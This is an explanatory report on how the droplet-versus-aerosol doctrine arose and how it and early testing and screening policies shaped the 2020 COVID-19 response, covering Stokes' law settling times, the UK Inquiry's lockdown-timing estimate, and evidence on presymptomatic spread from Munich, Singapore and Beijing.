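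Investigators also made a related mistake in the other direction. People sometimes shared a room with a measles patient and stayed well, and investigators took this as evidence against airborne spread. But infected people differ greatly in how much virus they breathe out, so many will infect nobody in the room even when the disease is airborne. Better evidence comes from observations for which airborne and droplet spread predict different results, such as whether ventilation reduces infection or whether people who were never near the patient fall ill.

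The doctrine survived partly because its main advice worked. In the 1850s a British commission recommended at least three feet between beds in barracks, and soldiers had less respiratory illness, as one would expect whatever the route of transmission. In *Living Through the Scientific Revolution From Droplet to Aerosol Transmission*, Bettag and Bittner (2026) accept that the droplet view was wrong for COVID-19 but suggest, as clinicians, that some precautions designed for droplets may still be good enough, such as treating meningococcal meningitis in rooms with ordinary ventilation. They would decide such cases on clinical evidence. It is a mistake to infer the mechanism from the success of distancing and then use that mechanism to rule out other measures, such as opening windows.

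The distance of one or two metres also has a weak basis. In the 1890s Carl Flügge's laboratory in Breslau had volunteers rinse their mouths with a harmless bacterium and then speak, cough or sneeze in a room full of culture dishes. Colonies grew as far as about 2 metres from speakers, 4 metres from coughers and 9 metres from sneezers. Flügge's team waited as long as five hours for particles to settle, and used "droplet" for particles of every size. Later writers applied the word only to large ones. Randall and colleagues found that Flügge had named a distance of about one metre only for tuberculosis, and tied it to a particular length of exposure and an estimated infectious dose of 400 bacilli. In the 1940s researchers photographed sneezes, but their pictures covered only a metre or two and missed the smallest particles, which probably made that zone seem more important than it was.

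### Tuberculosis and the 5-micrometre error

In a study published in 1962, William Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills finally produced proof that sceptics accepted that tuberculosis could spread through the air. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to a colony of 150 guinea pigs, and about three animals a month became infected. A control group breathed air from the same ward after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria, and none of those animals caught the disease. Since the guinea pigs had no contact with the patients and were out of range of any spray, only floating particles could have infected them.

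Tuberculosis was the first important natural disease that modern medicine accepted as airborne, and it became the model for all the others. This caused a new problem because tuberculosis is unusual in that the bacterium has to reach the deepest part of the lung to start an infection. Research on dusty workplaces in the 1930s and 1940s had suggested that only particles of about 5 micrometres or less get that far. The nose and upper airways catch nearly all the larger ones. Langmuir cited this finding in a 1951 warning about biological weapons, and by 1964 he was using 5 micrometres as the boundary between large droplets and aerosols.

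The 5-micrometre figure, which described how deep a particle travels into the lung, came to be treated as the limit for whether it floats. Randall and colleagues traced the citations behind the definitions used by WHO and CDC. Many documents gave no source for the limit, and others led back to Wells's 1934 papers, which do not contain it. Randall and colleagues found no text that explicitly links the two ideas, so the exact moment of the mix-up has to be inferred. It is much more certain that the limit is wrong, because anyone can check it.

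A small sphere falling through still air quickly reaches a steady speed. For fine particles, Stokes' law gives this speed as

v = ρgd² / 18μ

where ρ is the density of the particle (1,000 kg/m³ for water), g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), d is the diameter and μ is the viscosity of air (about 0.000018 Pa·s). For a 5-micrometre particle, v is about 0.00076 metres per second. Falling 1.5 metres, roughly the height of an adult's mouth, takes about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes.

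Under Stokes' law, falling speed rises with the square of the diameter, so a 100-micrometre particle should fall 400 times as fast as a 5-micrometre one and land in 5 seconds. The law slightly overstates the speed of particles this large, and correcting for the extra drag gives about 6 seconds.

| Diameter (micrometres) | Falling speed | Time to fall 1.5 m in still air |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.035 mm/s | 12 hours |
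| 5 | 0.8 mm/s | About half an hour |
| 10 | 3 mm/s | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 27 mm/s | Just under a minute |
| 100 | 250 mm/s | 6 seconds |

Randall and colleagues note that indoor air moves at a few centimetres per second or more. Air moving at 5 centimetres per second would carry a 100-micrometre particle about 30 centimetres sideways before it landed. A 5-micrometre particle could travel 100 metres, so in practice it circulates until it leaves through a window, sticks to a surface or is inhaled.

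Exhaled droplets also shrink as they dry, and they leave the mouth in a warm, turbulent puff that keeps them aloft, so no single diameter exactly separates droplets from aerosols. Jimenez and colleagues give a range of 60 to 100 micrometres, depending on conditions. In *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission*, written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Beggs (2024) puts the line at about 100. Either way, the official limit was too low by a factor of at least 12 in diameter, and so by more than a thousand in volume.

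Guidelines that put the upper size limit for aerosols at 5 micrometres wrongly classed everything larger as falling within a metre or two, including particles that float for several minutes. This error matters more for SARS-CoV-2 than for a disease that has to reach the deep lung, because SARS-CoV-2 can also start an infection in the nose and throat, where larger aerosols settle.

### An unequal burden of proof

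Specialists presumed that respiratory diseases spread by droplets, and they accepted that a disease was airborne only after investigators had ruled out every alternative. For example, when smallpox broke out in a German hospital in 1970, investigators excluded all other plausible routes before concluding that the virus had travelled through the air. They admitted that they "were initially prejudiced" against this possibility. Other experts then described the outbreak as a unique exception, and smallpox was still classified as a droplet disease.

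Measles and chickenpox are among the most contagious diseases, yet by Jimenez and colleagues' count, resistance to classing them as airborne lasted seven decades. Opinion changed in the 1980s, after several outbreaks in which people caught the infection without ever being in the same room as the patient. In 1985, most public health institutions still described measles as a droplet disease. Langmuir, who had also insisted on this, eventually conceded that Wells had been right.

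A standard of this kind favours the recognition of highly contagious airborne diseases. A very contagious virus will sooner or later infect somebody down a corridor, where no droplet could have reached. A less contagious one may spread entirely by aerosol but mostly infect people sitting together, so specialists will rarely get the proof they require. They may then conclude that airborne diseases are always extremely contagious, when they have failed to recognise the others. Tuberculosis is a counterexample, since it is exclusively airborne but spreads less readily than COVID-19.

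There is a case for requiring stronger evidence of airborne spread than of droplet spread. *Recognition of aerosol transmission of infectious agents*, a 2019 commentary, points out that calling a disease airborne can greatly change the type and cost of the precautions a hospital needs. Few hospitals could put every patient with a cough in an isolation room with its own air supply. Fear of airborne spread could also harm patients. In the 1890s the physician Georg Cornet worried that if the breath of tuberculosis patients carried the disease, society would cast them out like lepers. These are good reasons to want solid evidence before ordering expensive measures everywhere. But they do not make droplet spread any more likely, and they apply least well to a new and dangerous disease, for which nobody has had time to gather proof of either route.

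### SARS and the state of opinion in 2019

The SARS epidemic of 2003 gave specialists a chance to reconsider. Investigators linked several hospital outbreaks to airborne spread, along with a large outbreak at Amoy Gardens, a housing estate of closely packed towers in Hong Kong. The virus appears to have moved between flats there through an air shaft, and possibly between buildings on the wind. Chapin had looked for this kind of spread between households in Providence and not found it.

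Most IPC specialists did not change their minds. WHO has described the SARS virus as airborne, but in 2015 a prominent specialist wrote of a "general consensus that SARS is not airborne". The same specialist later sat on WHO's infection control committee for COVID-19. Many specialists settled on a compromise in which the virus became airborne only during "aerosol-generating procedures", such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Some staff who carried out these procedures had caught SARS, but the evidence that the procedures caused the infections was weak. The compromise also did not account for the aerosol that patients produce whenever they cough, talk or breathe.

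Containing SARS may have made the droplet view look better supported than it was. Jimenez and colleagues say that specialists took the eradication of smallpox to confirm that it spread by droplets, although tracing and isolation had worked because patients became infectious only once they were visibly ill. The same reasoning applies to SARS, since Fraser and colleagues' formula for when isolation works does not include the route of transmission.

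Evidence against the droplet view was available to specialists who still held it in 2019. Beggs lists researchers who had published since 2006 on the role of aerosols in spreading influenza, including Raymond Tellier, Donald Milton and Ben Cowling. Others had found infectious influenza virus in exhaled breath and in the air of rooms, and had shown that the dose needed to infect volunteers was about 100 times smaller when they inhaled the virus as an aerosol than when they received it in the nose. Vets had long accepted that some animal coronaviruses and influenza viruses travel through the air, in some cases for kilometres. When the pandemic began, WHO and CDC still described human influenza as spreading through droplets and contaminated surfaces.

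## How the existing plans were applied, January to March 2020

In January 2020 health officials outside China tried to find and isolate infected travellers before they spread the virus. Isolation had ended SARS, but it works only if officials can tell who is infected.

### Screening travellers for fever

On 17 January, CDC began screening passengers from Wuhan at airports in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Staff took their temperatures and asked about coughs and other symptoms. The first confirmed American patient had landed in Seattle two days earlier. According to health officials, he had no symptoms on arrival, so the same checks would have missed him.

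Fever checks work badly in a growing epidemic because most infected people caught the virus recently. If infections double every three days and incubation takes five days, people infected in the last five days make up 1 − 2^(−5/3), or just over two thirds, of everyone infected so far, and none of them has symptoms yet. About a fifth of the rest never develop symptoms. Even a perfect check for symptoms would find only about a quarter of infected travellers. If infections doubled every six days, it would find about 45%.

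CDC later reported that by mid-September its staff had screened some 766,000 travellers. They tested 35 of them and found nine infections.

British officials decided against thermal scanners, largely for the reasons WHO had given in its influenza guidance. Health teams instead met flights from Wuhan and gave passengers advice. This approach avoided a false sense of security at the airport but relied on travellers to report their own symptoms later.

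### Testing only people linked to China

A case definition sets out the symptoms and exposures that make someone a suspected case, and in early 2020 it also determined who could be tested. CDC's first criteria required a fever, signs of lower respiratory illness, and either recent travel to Wuhan or close contact with a suspected patient. In February CDC extended the travel criterion to the rest of mainland China, but travellers from outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan, generally qualified only if they were ill enough to need hospital care. Britain had a similar rule and extended it to several other places in Asia on 7 February.

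These criteria were reasonable at first. Tests were scarce, thousands of people had ordinary winter coughs, and a traveller from Wuhan was far more likely than anyone else to have the virus. They became a problem when officials used the results to judge whether the virus was spreading locally.

In a hypothetical city, 200 people are infected, ten of whom caught the virus in China. Doctors test only travellers with symptoms and find six cases, all linked to China. The official figures therefore show no local spread, although 190 people caught the virus in the city. The figures would be the same without those 190 infections, so they are no evidence for or against local spread, but they are easy to read as reassurance. Testing the contacts of confirmed patients helps only with chains of infection that start from a known case.

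The travel criterion also covered the wrong countries. Geneticists later compared virus samples from British patients and traced most imported chains of infection to Spain, France and Italy, and less than 1% to China.

A woman in northern California, whose positive result came back on 26 February, was the first known COVID-19 patient in the United States with no link to travel or to another case. Her hospital said CDC's criteria had delayed the test by several days. CDC then extended testing to patients with severe, unexplained respiratory illness, and in early March it let doctors decide whom to test.

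Researchers in Seattle found local spread by testing without official approval. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist, was running a study that collected nose swabs from people with flu-like symptoms. Officials would not approve testing the swabs for the new virus, partly because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients. Chu's team tested them anyway in late February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled.

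### Italy finds local spread

Italy had stopped direct flights from China at the end of January, and its rules limited testing to people with a link to China. On 20 February Annalisa Malara, an anaesthetist in Codogno, south-east of Milan, was treating a fit man of 38 whose pneumonia kept getting worse. He had not been to China. He had dined with a colleague who had, but that colleague later tested negative. Malara ordered a test outside the normal protocol, and it was positive.

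Doctors found dozens more cases within days, and the government sealed off 11 towns. Italian investigators later concluded that the virus had already reached most municipalities in southern Lombardy by the time of this first diagnosis. Malara detected the outbreak, which was already large, because she tested for an unlikely disease after an ordinary diagnosis failed.

After Codogno, other European governments had less excuse for relying on their own low case counts. Before the outbreak there, Italy had also confirmed only a few cases, all linked to China, under a similar testing rule. A low count in Britain or France therefore did not show that either country was better off than Lombardy had been a week earlier. Officials added northern Italy to their lists of risky places, but testing still depended on a link to a listed place.

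### The emergency declaration and the lost month

There had been evidence since mid-January that official counts were too low. According to a *Financial Times* investigation republished by the NZ Herald, Wuhan reported only a few dozen cases while infected travellers from the city were turning up in Bangkok and then Tokyo. On 17 January a team at Imperial College London used three such exported cases to estimate the size of the outbreak. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people, so any one person had about a 1 in 580 chance of flying abroad within ten days. Three infected travellers therefore implied roughly 1,700 cases in the city. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was ten times the official count of 41.

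WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split on the question. The declaration did not require governments to take any particular measure. The committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread through early detection, isolation, contact tracing and social distancing. WHO's influenza guidance, by contrast, had advised against contact tracing.

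Few governments acted on the WHO's declaration of an international emergency. The Independent Panel, in the summary of its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), criticises the declaration procedure as much too slow, but also says that too many countries then took a "wait and see" approach. It calls February 2020 "a lost month" in which many more countries could have tried to contain the virus. The Panel believes aggressive containment could have forestalled the pandemic. That is harder to establish than the delay, because countries would have had to find infections without symptoms, and some probably had undetected outbreaks before February.

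Hallett used the same phrase about Britain in November 2025. In her account, the warning signs were clear once scientists knew that China had far more cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread abroad. All four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of the population would catch it. Yet Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. Ireland (2025), in *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*, adds that neither COBRA nor the cabinet met during the February school holiday. The Inquiry attributes Johnson's lack of urgency to other priorities and to optimism that the virus would come to nothing, neither of which is the same as naivety.

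Assurances from the health department made matters worse. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls them misleading and says that people widely believed the UK was well prepared. The influenza plan's scenario, which allowed for 837,500 deaths, makes that belief easier to understand. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) later estimated that the virus killed about 1% of the people it infected in England at the start of the first wave. At that rate, about 536,000 people would have died if 80% of the UK's 67 million people had caught it. An official could therefore take the new virus seriously and still think that the existing plan covered it.

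Comparisons with seasonal influenza encouraged people to take the virus less seriously. On 9 March President Donald Trump said that influenza had killed 37,000 Americans in the previous year, that the new virus had killed 22, and that nobody shut down the economy for influenza. Both numbers were about right, but he was comparing the total for a whole season with an early count in an epidemic that was doubling every few days. If deaths double every three days, 22 become 37,000 in 32 days. The American count passed 37,000 in the third week of April, about 40 days after Trump's comparison, even with much of the country under stay-at-home orders.

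### From containment to the influenza plan

On 3 March the UK government published an action plan with four parts: contain, delay, research and mitigate. The government moved from "contain" to "delay" on 12 March, a week after England's first recorded death. It told anyone with a new persistent cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days. Health staff stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital and largely stopped tracing their contacts.

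The UK's approach was close to the influenza plan. On 13 March Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the aim was to lower and broaden the peak, not to suppress the epidemic completely. The approach could not stop a virus that people often passed on before they had a cough or fever. At first, even people who lived with a patient did not have to stay at home. Ending community testing also removed the best source of information on how fast the virus was spreading.

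The government changed course within days. On 16 March it asked whole households to quarantine if one member fell ill, and told everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. Imperial College published a model the same day that became a large part of the official case for lockdown. In the model, even a well-designed mitigation policy led to about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and demand for hospital care several times greater than capacity. The influenza planners had accepted deaths on this scale in advance, but ministers were unwilling to accept them when they had to make the actual decision.

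The four governments then had to improvise lockdowns. Hallett found that none of them had planned for a lockdown or for how to end one, although plans for both should have existed from the outset.

### Too few tests, or too little suspicion

Some of the early failures were due to limited capacity, which can occur even when an agency understands the threat. CDC sent test kits to American public health laboratories in early February, and many laboratories found within days that the kits gave false signals on samples without the virus. CDC's later investigation found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. Other laboratories needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator, before they could use their own tests. The regulator did not relax this rule until 29 February.

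The UK quickly developed a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, according to the UK Covid Inquiry's seventh report, published in November 2026 and summarised in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. The report found that this shortage led to the halt in community testing in March, which left policymakers with little data on transmission or symptoms.

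Officials also gave a reason for the halt besides the shortage of tests. Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, told a press conference in late March that there comes a point in a pandemic when community testing and contact tracing are no longer appropriate. This is the influenza planners' view, and it would have been a reason to stop even with plenty of tests.

A shortage of tests is also a weak explanation for the failure to look for local spread, because looking takes few tests. Suppose that 1% of hospital patients with unexplained pneumonia and no travel history have the virus. Testing 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.99^300). The UK had tested more than 10,000 people by the end of February, so it could have spared 300 tests. England began sampling patients with flu-like symptoms in some hospitals and general practices only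 in the last week of February, after the discovery in Codogno.

The American case is less clear, because CDC had tested fewer than 500 people by then, apart from those evacuated from abroad. Still, the shortage of tests and the narrow criteria probably reinforced each other. Laboratories could not test many people, so CDC restricted who qualified, and the few cases found made the need for more tests seem less urgent.

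In the terms taken from ecology, the faulty kits belong at level 3, where the response is right but ineffective. Assuming that an untested population was uninfected belongs at level 1 or 2. Hallett's account of February has elements of both, because in it the governments learned that the test and trace system was inadequate for a pandemic but then did not take the steps needed to fix it.

### The cost of a week

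If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3)). The actual growth rate in Britain is uncertain. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) estimated it from deaths in England and Wales, while *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used confirmed cases in England.

| Basis | Doubling time | One week multiplies infections by |
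| --- | --- | --- |
| Round figure | 3 days | 5.0 |
| Deaths in England and Wales (Dropkin) | 2.7 days | 5.9 |
| Confirmed cases in England (Arnold and colleagues) | 3.6 days | 3.8 |

Growth this fast also makes any count out of date. People who die of COVID-19 typically do so about three weeks after infection. If 1% of infected people die, one death suggests about 100 infections three weeks earlier. Those would have doubled seven times, to about 12,800, by the day of the death. This estimate is very rough because a single death may come early or late by chance. But a government that waits for deaths before acting will face a far larger epidemic than the number of deaths suggests.

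Ministers also have to wait to see whether their measures work. Arnold and colleagues found that growth in confirmed cases slowed from about 21% a day to 6% between 20 and 23 March, several days after the first social distancing measures. Cases began to fall only between 3 and 7 April, well after the lockdown. So on 23 March nobody could tell from the case figures whether the measures of 16 March would have been enough. Hallett argues that adopting them earlier would have left time to find out, and might conceivably have made a lockdown unnecessary.

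### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. It comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, who divided the population by age and region, with separate compartments for hospitals and care homes, and fitted the model to data on deaths, admissions, hospital beds, tests and antibodies. They then simulated the epidemic with different lockdown dates. Locking down a week earlier reduced simulated deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), so the estimated reduction ranges from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Locking down a week later raised simulated deaths to 132,800.

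The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling "has established" the figure. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this wording as too certain in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The regulator also checked the model's assumptions with Neil Ferguson of Imperial College, who had given the figure in evidence. Ferguson confirmed that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the summary had described the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

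The difference could be large. When every measure comes a week earlier, the reduction in cases depends on how fast the epidemic grew without any measures. Arnold and colleagues moved both sets of measures a week earlier and found that there would have been 74% fewer cases by 1 June, as 3.8-fold weekly growth implies, and 34,000 fewer deaths. But they estimated that cases grew only about 1.5-fold a week once social distancing took effect, so moving just the lockdown would have prevented perhaps a third of cases. The 48% in the Inquiry's figure lies between the two, so readers can't tell from its size which measures were moved, and the published paper does not state this explicitly.

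Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and that the full report used more careful words. The Inquiry kept its finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which it bases on all the evidence it heard, not only this model.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using Knock and colleagues' model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates. The model let the rate of transmission change direction only at 12 chosen dates, most of them dates of government decisions. If people reduced transmission themselves a few days before an order, the fall could look like an effect of the order. It also assumed that nobody infects others before the symptomatic stage. This makes the time between one infection and the next too long, so R has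 to be higher to match the observed growth.

Wood and Wit rebuilt the model, replacing the fixed dates with a flexible curve and correcting the timings. They found that R was probably below 1, and infections falling, some days before the lockdown. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) reached the same conclusion by working backwards from the dates of deaths. In Sweden, which had no full lockdown, fatal infections began to decline only a day or two later than in the UK.

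*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an analysis by two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They rightly say that the result depends on assumptions nobody can test directly. They also say that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, but Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

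The estimate is also limited because it stops on 1 July, as Knock and colleagues point out. With fewer infections in the spring, fewer people would have had immunity in the autumn, and the second wave could have been larger unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures. Some of the 23,000 deaths might then have happened later in the year.

The number is too uncertain to measure the harm caused by the delay, but the dispute is mainly about which measures reversed the epidemic. Wood and Wit do not argue that the government should have waited longer. If they are right that people's behaviour and the milder measures brought R below 1, the government could have reversed the epidemic earlier without a lockdown, and the weeks before 16 March matter more than the week after.

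## Spread by people without symptoms, January to July 2020

Fever checks and advice to stay at home when ill depend on infected people having symptoms and noticing them. On 30 January 2020, the day WHO declared an international emergency, doctors in Munich published evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Western health agencies took about two more months to reflect this evidence in their advice.

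### The Munich cluster

On 27 January Camilla Rothe, an infectious disease specialist at Munich University Hospital, learned that her patient was Germany's first known case. He was a 33-year-old businessman who had not been abroad, but a week earlier he had attended meetings with a colleague visiting from Shanghai, who tested positive after flying home. He fell ill on 24 January, soon felt better and went back to work on the 27th. Rothe, Schunk and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* that the visitor had shown no signs of illness during her stay.

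Three more employees tested positive on 28 January. One had met the visitor, but the other two had been in contact only with the businessman. *Evidence Supporting Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Furukawa, Brooks and Sobel, 2020), a review by CDC staff, lists these two as people he infected before he fell ill.

Earlier signs had included a ten-year-old boy who tested positive without symptoms after a trip to Wuhan, along with six relatives who had coughs and fevers (WHDH, *Silent spread of coronavirus keeps scientists grasping for clues*). China's health minister had also warned that people might pass on the virus during incubation. But most experts expected a coronavirus to behave like SARS. On 28 January Anthony Fauci, head of the American institute for infectious disease research, told a press briefing that people without symptoms had never driven an outbreak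 of a respiratory virus. Fauci at first thought the Munich letter settled the question, as quoted in Science Chronicle's *NEJM study claiming novel coronavirus can be transmitted during incubation period flawed* (2020), but other scientists were disputing it within days.

### The visitor's mild symptoms

Rothe's team had not spoken to the visitor and relied on a summary from health officials who had telephoned her. A further interview on 5 February produced a more detailed timeline, which the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Transmission of 2019-nCoV infection from an asymptomatic contact in Germany* (2020) summarises. Around midnight on 20 January she woke feeling warm but not feverish, and took a medicine containing paracetamol. The next afternoon she felt tired, which she put down to jet lag, and had slight pain in some muscles. She first reported feeling sick on 23 January, after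 arriving in Shanghai.

By then the journal *Science* had called the letter flawed, and a senior WHO official, Sylvie Briand, had shared that article on Twitter. DW's *Germany* (2020) reports that Sweden's public health agency said the letter contained "major flaws and errors". Germany's national health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, also objected but said it could not rule out symptomless transmission in single cases. Scientific American added an editor's note to *Study Reports First Case of Coronavirus Spread by Asymptomatic Person* (2020), warning readers of faulty information. Michael Hoelscher, Rothe's head of department, conceded that he would now phrase the claim differently.

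The critics were right that the visitor was not asymptomatic. But isolating the sick depends on people knowing they are sick, and neither she nor her colleagues suspected an infection during two days of meetings. A fever check would probably have missed her too, especially after a dose of paracetamol, which lowers fever. The correction also did not affect the cases of the two colleagues who had caught the virus from the businessman.

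Some of the critics had reached much the same conclusion. Gulf News' *How the world missed COVID-19’s silent spread*, a syndicated *New York Times* investigation, describes a second paper on the same patients, by a team from the Robert Koch Institute and the Bavarian health authority. The team submitted it to another journal three hours after Rothe's and never published it. Its wording differed mainly in allowing that patients might have symptoms too mild to recognise.

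In the second week of February, virologists found a shared mutation in the virus from two of the Munich patients. The two had sat back to back in the company canteen, and one had turned round to borrow the other's salt (World Economic Forum, 2020). Neither had symptoms at the time. Merle Böhmer, who led the government team and had doubted symptomless spread, was now convinced and reported the finding to WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). According to Gulf News, neither included it in its regular reports.

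Böhmer, Buchholz and colleagues, in *Investigation of a COVID-19 outbreak in Germany*, reconstructed the whole cluster of 16 cases that followed from the visitor. One infection probably happened before the infecting person had symptoms, and possibly five more did. Another four, and possibly nine, happened on the day the infecting person's symptoms began. Health officials ended the outbreak by ordering close contacts to quarantine for 14 days, so contact tracing could still work despite spread before symptoms.

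### Testing everyone in a closed group

Most countries tested only people with symptoms, so they could not tell how many infected people had no symptoms. The first useful counts came from groups where doctors tested people whether or not they were ill.

On 1 February Germany flew 126 people home from Hubei. *Transmission and clinical characteristics of asymptomatic patients with SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that two tested positive and neither was ill. The standard test detects viral genetic material, which does not prove that a person is infectious. But Furukawa and colleagues note that laboratory staff also grew live virus from both travellers.

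A much larger count came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship that Japan quarantined at Yokohama. On 5 March the Japanese health ministry announced that 410 of the 696 infected people on board, or 59%, had no symptoms. The 410 included asymptomatic and presymptomatic people.

At a nursing home in King County, Washington, investigators followed infected residents and could distinguish those who developed symptoms later from those who did not. *Persistent Detection and Infectious Potential of SARS-CoV-2 Virus in Clinical Specimens* reports that 27 infected residents (56%) had no symptoms when tested. Of these, 24 later developed symptoms. Laboratory staff grew live virus from 7 of 11 specimens taken from such residents before they fell ill. Carers who isolated only residents with symptoms would therefore have left more than half of the infected residents among the others.

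The answers also depend on how carefully investigators ask. In *Follow-up investigation of asymptomatic COVID-19 cases at diagnosis in Busan, Korea*, ten patients had no reported symptoms at diagnosis. When investigators checked again, two said they had felt ill after all and four had since developed symptoms, which left four in the asymptomatic group.

### Tracing infections to people who felt well

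Finding live virus in people without symptoms shows that they could infect others, but investigators have to work out who infected whom, and when, to confirm that they do.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Presymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, reviewed all 243 cases that Singapore had confirmed by 16 March. They looked for patients who had met an infected person before that person fell ill and had no other known exposure. Ten of the 157 locally acquired cases (6.4%), spread over seven clusters, met these criteria. In one cluster, two tourists from Wuhan visited a church and fell ill three and five days later. A woman who sat in one of their seats later on the day of the visit also caught the virus, and investigators identified her from camera footage.

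These cases were more convincing than the earlier reports from China. Furukawa and colleagues list nine Chinese family or work clusters, and in nearly all of them the virus might have been circulating undetected nearby, so the second patient could have caught it from a stranger. Singapore had little community spread at the time, and Germany had almost none in January. The CDC staff's table of such reports lists strengths instead of limitations only for the Munich letter and the Singapore study.

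Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues (2020), in *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19*, analysed contact tracing in Beijing from January and February. Investigators used receipts, electronic payments and phone locations to help patients remember where they had been. Of 100 people who caught the virus from a known source, 15 had met that person only before the person's symptoms appeared, in most cases over a meal. Another 19 had contact only afterwards. The remaining 66 had contact both before and after, and could have been infected at either time. Presymptomatic transmission therefore accounted for at least 15% of these infections, and for up to 81% if all 66 were infected before the source had symptoms.

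A business meeting shows how infectious someone can be just before falling ill. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission from Presymptomatic Meeting Attendee, Germany* (Hijnen, Marzano and colleagues, 2020) describes 14 people who spent nine and a half hours in a Munich hotel room on 20 and 21 February. One of them, an Italian dermatologist, had probably caught the virus from a patient in Milan on 18 February. He felt well throughout the meeting and sought care for a fever after getting home. At least 11 of the other 13 caught the virus. Researchers investigate meetings like this because many participants fall ill, so this case reveals little about what usually happens.

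### Estimating the share of transmission

Researchers can also estimate the timing of infections from the dates on which people fall ill. The serial interval is the time between the start of symptoms in one patient and in the person they infect. It consists of the delay between the first patient's symptoms and the moment of infection, plus the second patient's incubation period. On average, then,

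delay from symptoms to transmission = serial interval − incubation period.

Early studies put the serial interval at about four days and the incubation period at about five, so the average transmission happened about a day before the infecting person had symptoms. In the Munich cluster both were four days, which puts the average transmission at the start of symptoms. These estimates rely on people's memories, and patients tend to blame a recent contact for an infection they may have caught earlier. That mistake makes the serial interval look too short and presymptomatic transmission look more common than it was.

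In *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020), He, Lau and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how infectiousness changes over time. From 77 pairs of patients in which one had infected the other, they estimated that 44% of infections happened before the first patient had symptoms (95% confidence interval 25% to 69%). In a separate group of 94 patients, throat swabs contained the most virus when symptoms began, which is consistent with infectiousness peaking around then.

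Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, combined presymptomatic and asymptomatic transmission in a CDC model. They assumed that 30% of infected people never develop symptoms and that these people are 75% as infectious as others. Their share of transmission is then

0.3 × 0.75 / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) = 24%.

They also assumed that infectiousness peaks five days after infection, the median time at which symptoms begin. On that basis, presymptomatic people cause another 35% of transmission, for a total of 59%. Moving the peak a day earlier raises the total to 67%, and moving it a day later lowers it to 51%. Even with a peak two days after the median onset of symptoms and no transmission from people who never develop symptoms, presymptomatic people cause more than a quarter of infections.

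### Why the figures differ

The published figures range from 6% to more than 70%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The table includes a study cited by Furukawa and colleagues that compared when linked patients in China fell ill. It also includes *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*, which models the cruise ship outbreak, and *Analysis of Asymptomatic and Presymptomatic Transmission in SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak, Germany, 2020* (Bender, Brandl and colleagues, 2021), which investigates an outbreak that began at carnival events in southern Germany.

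| Study | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, Wei and colleagues | Local cases with a presymptomatic source and no other known exposure | 6.4% |
| Linked patients in China | Second patients who fell ill before the first | 13% |
| Beijing, Zhang and colleagues | Infected contacts who met the source only before symptoms | 15%, with an upper limit of 81% |
| He, Lau and colleagues | Estimated share of infections from presymptomatic people | 44% |
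| German carnival outbreak, Bender and colleagues | Infected contacts outside the household who met the source only before symptoms | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Johansson and colleagues | Assumed share from presymptomatic and asymptomatic people together | 59% |
| *Diamond Princess* model | Estimated share from asymptomatic people alone | 69% (range 20% to 85%) |

The first three figures are minimums. Tracers in Singapore and Beijing counted an infection as presymptomatic only when they could rule out a later contact or another source, which is hard when people live together. The study of linked patients missed everyone who caught the virus before the first patient had symptoms but fell ill after that patient did. Models assign a share of the uncertain infections to presymptomatic spread, so their estimates are higher and depend more on assumptions.

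Isolating the sick also raises the share of spread that comes from people without symptoms. This probably inflated both the carnival figure and the 44% estimated by He, Lau and colleagues, who studied places where health officials were actively finding and isolating patients.

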